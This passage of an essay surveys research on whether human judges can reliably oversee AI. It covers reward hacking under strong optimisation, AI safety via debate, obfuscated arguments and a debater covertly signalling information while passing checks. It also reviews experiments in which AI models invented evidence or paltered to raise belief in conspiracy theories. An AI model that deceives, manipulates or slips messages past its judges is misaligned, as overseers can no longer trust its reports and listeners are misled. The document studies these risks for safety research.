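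Later work has found the same pattern more widely, though not everywhere. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. But according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), their analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. For example, a reward model that scored every answer ten points too high would do no harm, because it would still rank the answers correctly.

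Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much search a given amount of feedback can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, this fitted the results closely. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so a thousand times as much feedback supports twice the divergence and about 41% more gain.

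All of these experiments measure how a model that imitates a judge fails, while Yudkowsky's argument is about the judge itself. A reward model trained on people's choices has two kinds of error, because its scores differ from people's opinions and those opinions differ from the truth. Gao and colleagues say their set-up captures only the first kind.

More feedback mainly reduces that first kind. If training is split into k rounds, with new comparisons for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final score goes up by βd log k. Suppose the model has discovered a phrase that reward models score highly but people dislike. People will mark it down in the next round, and the new reward model will learn from their ratings. But if the phrase also fools people, they will mark it up, and the new reward model will favour it even more reliably. As reward models get better at predicting people's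 judgements, more of the remaining errors are ones people make themselves. Experiments that train AI on the approval of real people could test whether human judgement then breaks as Yudkowsky expects.

### Staying below the breaking point

Ngo replied that he thought he agreed with all of this. He saw it as a reason to be interested in debate, because an opposing AI might let people judge more complicated arguments than they could alone. He expected debate to fail eventually too, but hoped this would happen only after people had used it to find a better way to make AI safe. He had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. Debate would then only postpone the problem, though that may be enough if the better method arrives in time and doesn't depend on people's ratings.

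Another commenter, Ofer, considered the reply that developers don't need such a strong search, because many copies of an AI that performs at about human level would be very useful. Ofer warned that this level could be harder to achieve than it sounds, and quoted Yudkowsky's point that a Go program that imitated the great player Shusaku so well that scholars couldn't tell the difference would be harder to build than one that beat him. Similarly, it may be easier to train an AI that gets top ratings by breaking the operator than one that performs like a capable and honest person.

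Developers can limit search without imitating anyone, by choosing from 10 outputs instead of 10,000 or by stopping training early. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical argument for both the danger and this remedy. They study an AI that pursues a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Under their conditions, a capable enough AI causes a catastrophe unless its designers give it an impractically large amount of information about what they value. But they prove that, even with very little information, there is some measure and some limited amount of optimisation that does better than no optimisation, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

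The catastrophe theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about outcomes outside its group of similar ones. Human values are probably more predictable than that, so designers may need less information than the theorem implies. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an AI's abilities also limits the good it can do.

In practice, it is hard to know where to stop. Gui and colleagues used part of their data to set a limit on how many programs each reward model chose from, then tested that limit on the rest. In the six bad combinations, this raised the share of correct programs by about nine percentage points compared with always choosing from 32. But they could find the right limit only because they knew which programs were correct. Without an answer key, developers would see the ratings keep rising, with no sign that true value had begun to fall. They could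 find the limit on questions with known answers and stay well below it elsewhere, but judges may become unreliable sooner on questions that are harder to check.

Limiting search is therefore a solution for people who want modest improvements. But finding ideas well beyond what people could find themselves takes a stronger search, so limiting it only postpones the problem for anyone who wants AI to do that.

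The commenter William_S suggested restricting what people have to judge. He wouldn't expect the ratings to break down if the machine could output only single steps of a mathematical proof and the operator judged each one without seeing the steps before it. A harder theorem may need a longer proof, but the individual steps don't have to get harder. Where it applies, this answers Yudkowsky's argument, because if the operator never accepts an invalid step, even the strongest search has no operator errors to find.

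A machine that tries enough invalid steps will probably find one that fools even a very accurate operator, and a single invalid step can be enough to "prove" something false. Splitting up an argument doesn't remove this risk by itself. Gui and colleagues cite research by Bamba and colleagues (2025), which found that reward models that grade reasoning one step at a time can still give fluent steps high scores after those steps have been corrupted. For formal proofs, a computer program can do the checking instead.

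Most arguments don't divide into steps that anyone can check exactly. The case for a research plan might include the claim that a result in mice will probably hold in people, which a judge has to assess from experience. Small doubts also add up. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. William_S thought it was hard to know whether other arguments could be split up as proofs can, but worth trying to find out.

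## The view that an opponent makes listeners reliable

William_S's proposal needs a judge who checks every step of an argument. If two sides are arguing, the judge can skip the steps that neither side disputes. This is the idea behind *debate*, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other to lie.

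The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An AI that searches for the most persuasive false argument faces another AI that searches just as hard for the best reply. If the assumption is right, an opponent makes the judge much less likely to accept false claims and only a little less likely to accept true ones, so her likelihood ratio rises.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge choosing a holiday with advice from two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped listening after Alice's objection, she would have picked Alaska because she didn't know about the expedited service. The debate should end only when one side no longer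 expects to change her mind.

The AIs in a debate choose what to argue for, unlike lawyers or students in a debating club, so both can recommend Bali for a holiday if they think it is best. They also don't have to answer every point, because a debater can win by showing that just one of the opponent's claims is false.

### How one line of argument can stand for all of them

Ngo used to think debate was impractical, because debates between people aren't very good at finding the truth. A comparison with the board game Go, which Irving and colleagues also make, helped change his mind. Whether Black is winning from some position depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations. But if two very strong players finish the game and Black wins, that is good evidence that White had no winning reply at any point, since White would have played it. A beginner can count the final score even if they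 couldn't have judged any single move.

In the same way, a judge could follow one line of argument and treat the result as evidence about all the others. For this to work, whoever loses that line has to lose the whole debate. The rule would be too harsh for people, who often lose a point because they forgot something. Ngo thinks a better comparison is a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before it speaks. Even strong debaters will sometimes make mistakes, so he suggests running many debates to reduce the effect of chance.

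Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 170. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are 95 below 500 and 75 above. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and she has to split that range too. Each time, her two new figures must add up to the false one, so at least one of them is also false. After about ten splits, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime. For numbers up to a trillion, it would take about 40 splits.

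They also prove a general result by replacing the judge with a simple algorithm H, which looks at a question q and the statements made and outputs 1 if it sides with Alice. If each AI makes one statement, Alice can win when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here x is her argument and y is Bob's reply. Without Bob, she would need only some x that the judge accepts, which is the problem with training on approval. Longer debates add more layers of "there is" and "for every". With perfect players and enough turns, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with modest memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real AIs don't play perfectly and real judges aren't algorithms.

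### The judge's weaknesses are part of the game

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Ngo's post, thought the Go example showed why debate wouldn't work. The rules of Go determine who wins, and the AI only searches through possible moves. In a debate, the judge's reactions replace those rules. If some arguments move people for bad reasons, a stronger search will find them, and the opponent can reply only by trying to persuade the same flawed judge. A debater might also be able to make an argument that leaves the opponent no way to win, which no single stone can do in Go.

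Developers could try to correct the judge's weaknesses first, perhaps by giving her computer assistance. Steiner replied that the AI's safety would then come mainly from the correction, and debate would only be a way to search for things people approve of.

Irving and colleagues worried about this too, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice begins with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have to refute it with premises that both AIs accept and the judge doesn't. They suggest using several judges, choosing judges who are less prone to this bias, or training them. They also think an AI is unlikely to be able to manipulate the judge outright with a single short sentence, so Bob would have time to warn her. Yudkowsky's argument about a machine that writes highly rated sentences is a reason to doubt this, and neither side has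 shown how much text manipulation would take.

Another commenter pointed out that Steiner's objection was mainly about moral questions, and suggested that developers could instead train debaters on physics and mathematics, then ask them for a provably safe AI design. Steiner answered that deciding what counts as safe is a moral question. He said that if people had already written down what they wanted, the AIs could debate whether a design met that description, but he still wasn't sure judges could resist every dishonest way of arguing.

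Ngo's case for debate supports this narrower use. He thinks people mainly need debate to detect catastrophes, which should be easier than finding the truth about every subtle question. Harmful plans have consequences, so debaters could make predictions for the judge to test. Much like the groups that solved logic puzzles, debate depends on somebody being able to show that an answer is right or wrong, and the opponent helps by searching for the one fact that would show this to the judge.

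### When the judge can take in only a few facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, work out what happens when the judge runs out of patience. In their simplest model, *feature debate*, the world is a long list of facts, or "features", and the answer to a question is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. They announce answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise them. She starts with accurate probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule, and reaches a final estimate e. The first debater's score is

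|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|

and the second debater's score is the negative of this, so each wants an answer closer to the judge's estimate than the other's.

Suppose a machine works only if all four of its parts work. Each part has a 50% chance of working, and in fact all four do. If each debater can reveal two features, the honest one shows that two parts work, and the opponent reveals irrelevant features. The judge now thinks there is a 25% chance that the machine works, so the debater who says it's broken wins. With three features each, her estimate would be 50%, and with four it would be 100%. If one part were broken, though, the honest debater would need to reveal only that part.

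Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer always wins if it depends on at most N features, because one honest debater can reveal them all. If it depends on even one more, the judge's worst-case error can be as large as possible. For some questions, the error averages one half. For example, a judge who has to say whether the number of working parts is odd can only guess until she has seen the last one.

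The judge in Kovařík and Carey's example treats the facts she hears as if chance had selected them, a mistake that a sensible person might avoid. The opponent would have won at once by revealing a broken part, but he talked about paint instead. A judge who noticed this could conclude that all four parts work. Ngo's comparison with Go relies on the same inference, that a strong opponent who doesn't refute a claim probably can't. The inference would be easier to draw if the honest debater could say "all four parts work" and challenge the opponent to name one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey leave such general claims out of their model but expect them to be critical to the success of real debates.

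Some questions remain difficult even with an opponent, because the evidence is spread across many facts. Suppose a claim starts at even odds. Eight modest facts each add 1 to the natural logarithm of its odds, and two striking facts subtract 3 and 2. Together the ten facts add 3, which makes the claim about 95% likely. But if each side presents only its two strongest facts, the total is −3, and the judge thinks the claim is about 5% likely. Scott Alexander's case for paying Congress more would have this problem on television.

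A dishonest debater can also waste the judge's time by raising an alarming problem that has a solution. The honest debater must then spend one or more turns explaining the solution. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If it changes a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. But passing the test proves little, because in the examples of the machine and the eight modest facts, the order makes no difference and the judge still gets the wrong answer.

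### Flaws that neither side can find

A strong opponent's silence is evidence for an argument only if the opponent could have found any flaw in it. In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know which of Alice's two figures was false. *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which can arise when an opponent doesn't know where the flaw is.

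Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but its factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. When the opponent challenges one, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same claim about each part. If only one range contains a flaw each time and the opponent has to guess, the chance of picking the flawed range ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

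The opponent can say that there must be a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge may be unable to tell whether the flaw is real. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and she checks ten at random. All ten will pass if every step in the argument is right, but they will also all pass 99% of the time if exactly one step is wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so she learns almost nothing from her checks.

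Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by arguments that came up when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater can make one by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim is true, builds on it, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough false premises to support almost anything.

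Ngo wasn't too discouraged by this. The physics problems were meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with doctorates in physics, so better experts might have found the flaws. The debaters also couldn't support their claims by making predictions. And he thought debate would be useful even if it revealed only some of what an AI knows. Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short enough to check or that would still hold if they contained a few mistakes.

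### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with that subclaim, and so on until they reach something the judge can check directly. At each level, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction.

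Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and she and Bob both know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't deliberately pick the false one, so the one she picks is probably true and Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same trick at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point, so her confusing argument gives her almost no advantage.

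Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy of Alice's, Bob can compute probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth, using resources comparable to hers. But the proof doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy, because its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers. Training would have to find the strategy another way, and Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that the small models they trained under these rules didn't become truthful.

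An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires two further assumptions. She must know the right answer to every subclaim she uses. Her argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

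For example, suppose we want to know whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong for there to be no majority, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is 4 in this case. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In an argument with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, and a 1% chance of error in each step could give the conclusion up to a 10% chance of being wrong. The difference grows when subclaims have subclaims of their own, because the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10.

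If Alice is right but has only an unstable argument, she loses. Buhl and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the method then gives no answer, which is safer than a false one but not much use if it happens on most questions. The judge becomes an extreme case of the stubborn listener, who rejected many truths but whose agreement was good evidence. Barnes thinks this leaves the original problem unsolved. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she wrote that the problem had always been to tell honest unstable arguments from dishonest ones, and that ignoring both is an easy way to avoid being fooled.

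The theory is also still changing. The main theorem in the first version contained an error, which three new co-authors corrected by defining stability differently. The corrected paper, from July 2026, shows that Bob can win on average, using a strategy that depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives a protocol in which honest play wins on each individual question, whatever the other side does, with overwhelming probability in Bob's case. It also concludes that protocols can't improve much while they treat the judge as a black box, assuming only that it gives answers.

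Steiner raised the judge's weaknesses again in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Suppose people always rate gloomy claims as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she can word them to make the judge's own probabilities inconsistent. Bob then loses points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias was "a big issue". If people's answers to the simplest questions are biased, even an exhaustive examination of the argument could reach the wrong conclusion, and debate is only a faster substitute for such an examination. He hoped that better protocols could cope with some kinds of bias.

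### What a correct verdict leaves open

A judge can also decide the question correctly but be misled about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. That debater could prove it in many ways, but chooses evidence that also hints that the owners neglected maintenance. Nobody argues about maintenance, because that isn't the question. If the hint is false, the judge comes away with a false belief about the owners.

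Barnes and Christiano had already dealt with a related trick, in which every statement is true but together they suggest the wrong answer. They let the honest side debate which answer the statements really support, but this works only for the question under debate.

Holland and colleagues analyse the problem in an earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). One AI works through a long computation. At each step it reports the probability of the next result, and a random draw with that probability determines the result. The other AI can stop the process and ask the judge to check a report, but the check has to allow for small errors. The first AI can therefore adjust every report slightly up or down to signal something about a second question.

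For example, suppose the true probability is 50% at every step and the check tolerates errors of two percentage points. The debater reports 51% to suggest that the owners neglected the bridge and 49% to suggest that they didn't. Over 10,000 steps, the first signal produces about 5,100 positive results and the second about 4,900, each with a standard deviation of about 50. Someone who knew the code could count the results and identify the signal correctly about 98% of the time, even though every report passed the check.

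Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shading barely affects the debater's chance of winning. Shading of size Δ over T steps conveys information that grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until there is nothing left to convey. Half as much shading therefore needs about four times as many steps to convey the same information, but debate is meant for long computations.

These theorems concern how much a debater can communicate about the second question while the verdict on the first stays correct. They don't show that a human judge would notice the signal or be misled by it. The bridge example makes this plausible, since a person can pick up a hint about neglect without counting anything.

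Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the opponent challenge the average error over many steps. Random errors mostly cancel out, while shading in one direction doesn't, so a longer run of steps exposes smaller amounts of it. The judge has to do more work, and the method catches only shading that persists in one direction. A debater who reports every probability exactly can still choose which true facts about the bridge to mention.

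## Whether true claims have an advantage when an AI argues for them

A judge needs an opposing AI most if a single AI can persuade people of false claims about as easily as true ones. Several teams have tested this by telling an AI which side to argue and measuring how much people's beliefs change. If selection made listeners sensitive to truth, true claims should persuade them more. If conformity and self-interest determine what persuades people, truth should make little difference, and evidence shouldn't change people's beliefs much in either direction.

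### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The largest of these tests comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then exchanged messages with an AI, typically for five to ten minutes. The researchers chose at random whether the AI would argue for the theory or against it, and in three of the four studies they told it it could invent evidence. Another AI fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

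In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to hardly ever refuse a request. Average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough to rule out the truth having an average advantage of more than about one point. In the second study, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

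One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and made up evidence for it. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% confident.

Although the averages don't show it, large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first study, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which would raise a claim's probability of being true from 50% to 70%. Part of this gap may come from the scale, though. The average participant started slightly above the middle, and someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

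People also rated the AI that misled them more highly. They gave the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theories, and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had picked theories they found somewhat believable, so an AI that argued against those theories was questioning their judgement. Training an AI on these ratings would have rewarded it for misleading people.

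### What listeners can check

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why AI systems can talk people out of conspiracy theories. They removed one feature of the conversation at a time. With nothing removed, belief fell by 10.9 points on average in their first experiment. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. In a second experiment, a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. But when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy.

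This counts against the cynical view that people hold these theories only to comfort themselves or fit in with their friends, because facts shouldn't much affect beliefs held for those reasons. Belief fell by 8 points even among people who said their theory was very important to how they understood the world. Among those who said most people close to them agreed with their theory, belief fell by 7 points more than in a control group that talked to the AI about something else.

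These experiments also give little support to the view that listeners track truth, because the AI argued only against the theories. People responded to what looked like evidence, and invented evidence can look the same as real evidence. The hunter who hears an argument about tracks can go and look for them, but someone who reads about a secret government document in the middle of a chat usually can't check whether it exists.

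People seem to notice when the evidence wouldn't support the conclusion even if it were real. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, showed 1,192 people news headlines or trivia statements, along with an older model's verdict on whether each was true. Some also saw an explanation. When the model called a false headline true, logically invalid explanations were less convincing than valid ones by about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

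In that experiment, deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs about headlines more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues think this may be because false claims are more novel and emotional. Another possible reason is that many people already leaned towards the right answer, which left honest explanations less room to move them. Some of the study's labels may also be wrong. Its example of a deceptive trivia explanation is that an aircraft's "black box" is painted bright orange, which is true.

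Listeners seem better at judging whether a conclusion follows than whether the premises are true. Mercier and Sperber argued that a good argument lets a listener judge a claim without trusting the speaker. This works for a logic puzzle, where the listener already has all the premises, but when the speaker supplies the facts, the listener has to trust the speaker about them.

### True statements that support a false conclusion

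In their third study, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for the theories, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. Of its checkable claims for the theories, 6% were false, down from 23% in the second study.

A little under half of the drop in the misleading effect came from the AI changing sides. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. This part of the advantage for true claims came from what the AI argued, since listeners hadn't become any better at spotting falsehoods.

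In the other 85%, belief still rose by about 8 points. Costello and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *local truth*, whether each statement in an argument is true, from *global truth*, whether its conclusion is true. For example, an AI could point out that NASA lost the original recordings of the first moonwalk, that no stars appear in the photographs, and that the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. These statements are all true, but they suggest the landing was faked only if the AI leaves out other facts, such as that a camera set for a brightly lit surface won't pick up stars.

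Using true statements to mislead people is called *paltering*. The newspapers that reported mainly the other party's scandals did much the same. Paltering may also be common when an AI is free to lie. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims for a theory were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second, not much less than the overall averages. However, the researchers didn't control how accurate each conversation was. Some theories may have more suggestive facts behind them, which would make them easier to argue for both accurately and persuasively.

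The fourth study used four of the most advanced models then available and again gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1, compared with 20.9 and 18.5 for Grok 4, and 16.1 and 25.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude was better at raising belief and Gemini at lowering it, so neither side had a consistent advantage. Gemini's claims for the theories were false 89% of the time and Claude's 41%, yet Claude raised belief more. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that lying less is more persuasive, but it does suggest that an AI can be very misleading without lying constantly.

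When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to raise belief in the theories, it complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build an AI that favours the truth in this setting, but only where the AI already has the right answer, which limits how much this helps on questions that nobody has settled.

Paltering depends on leaving things out, so it may help to have the AI also give the case against its own answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured *false trust*, the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. False trust was very high when an explanation gave only points in the answer's favour, and lowest when it gave points on both sides. An AI that wanted to mislead people could still choose weak objections to its own answer, so giving both sides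 probably helps more with honest mistakes than with deliberate deception.

### Corrections, and what people are willing to share

A correction soon reversed the effect on the people whom the AI had misled. Costello and colleagues told them that the AI might have used false information, then had them talk to a second AI, which had read the first conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%.

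In the fourth study, people whom the AI had argued *out* of a theory also went through a correction, and their new opinions survived it. False claims were thus about as persuasive as true ones before the correction, and much less persuasive after it. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that the truth has an advantage, although the advantage appeared only after a second speaker made the correction. That speaker's job was also unusually easy, because it had seen the first AI's instructions and the researchers had already warned people that they might have heard falsehoods.

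Arguing for the truth also had more effect on what people were willing to post publicly. Participants in the fourth study wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than nine points, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemini produced no clear change.

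This gap was just as large among people whose private beliefs hadn't moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a social motive helped the truth here, contrary to the cynical view that such motives hinder it. Nobody published anything, so the results show only what people said they would do. The results may also not carry over to training, because people who rate an AI's answers privately have no reputation to protect. Their ratings are probably closer to their private beliefs than to what they would post.

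### When listeners already know something

Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure. Truth might have a greater advantage among people who know something about the subject. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. For each question, a persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was allowed to lie, or another person, who earned money for succeeding.

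People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. These large gaps may reflect what people already knew, since those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Some questions were very easy, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong, and a persuader assigned the wrong answer to that question was unlikely to convince many people.

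Claude raised quiz accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones, compared with people who took the quiz alone. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. These changes show no advantage for the truth, but accuracy had less room to rise than to fall, as Liu and colleagues point out. If nobody moved away from the answer Claude argued for, it corrected about 41% of the answers people would have got wrong and led people to get wrong about 22% of those they would have got right, so wrong answers were about twice as easy to change.

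Both calculations are correct. People who were right resisted Claude better than people who were wrong, but there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. As a result, after listening to an AI that was equally likely to argue for either side, people were 68.8% accurate, slightly less accurate than they were alone. Their agreement with an answer was also weaker evidence that it was right. A person alone was 2.4 times as likely to choose an answer when it was right as when it was wrong, but only 1.8 times as likely once Claude had argued for it.

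Jones and colleagues used harder questions. In an early test, people answered only 47% of the 30 questions correctly. One asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to the same size. In each of four experiments, participants answered all the questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, which always disagreed with them on the last one. In the first experiment, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the AI did no better arguing for true answers than for false ones. But with only about 60 conversations of each kind, the data would also fit a truth advantage of up to about nine points.

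Jones and colleagues then combined conversations from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the adviser's record might have affected the result. The AI won 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The advantage of true answers was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answers and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

Among people who were 90% confident, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI would persuade 77% of those who were wrong but only 60% of those who were right. Stubbornness can't explain this gap, because it would protect wrong answers as well as right ones. The people who were right may have had better reasons, which they could use when the AI challenged them. Consistent with this, true claims had no advantage when the adviser just stated an answer, with nothing to discuss.

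The advantage is narrow, though. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Some of the advantage may also have come from the AI conceding, which it did in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer and in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Nearly half of these concessions involved a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The starter must reach half its day 10 size on day 9, and the AI often couldn't keep arguing for day 5. Without the concessions, the overall truth advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, but its link with confidence became stronger.

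Jones and colleagues also warn that the true answers were the ones the AI would have given anyway. It may have been better at defending whatever its training had taught it. If so, an AI that had learned something false would be better at defending the falsehood. The results for human persuaders partly test this. When they had to argue against the answer they had first chosen, they succeeded 74% of the time if their new position was true and 26% if it was false. A true claim can therefore persuade people even when the speaker doesn't believe it, but people may also just be bad at defending things they think are false.

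### Judging the adviser instead of the argument

A listener who can't tell whether an argument is sound could still learn which advisers to trust. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave people an AI adviser that argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer, on a question the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. Among people who had seen the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with the good record persuaded 67% and the one with the bad record persuaded 21%.

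Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of people and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. People hadn't learned to avoid the bad adviser, though the difference was not significant and so doesn't show that they preferred it. They had often rejected its false claims in the earlier conversations, but apparently didn't conclude from this that it was unreliable.

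Participants in the quiz by Liu and colleagues did become more suspicious. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers stayed roughly the same. After people had seen Claude argue for a wrong answer and remained at least 80% confident in the right one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The easy questions may account for the difference between the two studies, because people can recognise wrong advice on an easy question without being shown the correct answer.

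### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much people knew at the start and how the researchers measured success.

| Experiment | Where people started | AI argued for the truth | AI argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first study | Unsure, 55 out of 100 | Belief moved 12.1 points | Belief moved 13.6 points |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | About 21% confident | Persuaded 76% | Persuaded 82% |
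| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | About 90% confident | Persuaded 78% | Persuaded 63% |
| Liu and colleagues, first study | 70% right when alone | Accuracy rose 12.2 points | Accuracy fell 15.1 points |

True claims had no measurable advantage when people had little basis for judging them, but when people knew something about the question, those who were right were less likely to change their minds. This fits the third view, that reliability depends on the question, better than the first two. It also means that truth will appear to have a larger advantage in quizzes than in the questions people usually bring to an AI, which tend to be about things they don't know.

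The type of question also affects how easily an AI can argue for a false claim. A person can partly work out whether the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball, but a claim about a secret government programme depends on documents she has never seen. An AI can invent those documents much more easily than it can make wrong arithmetic look right, as in the sourdough example.

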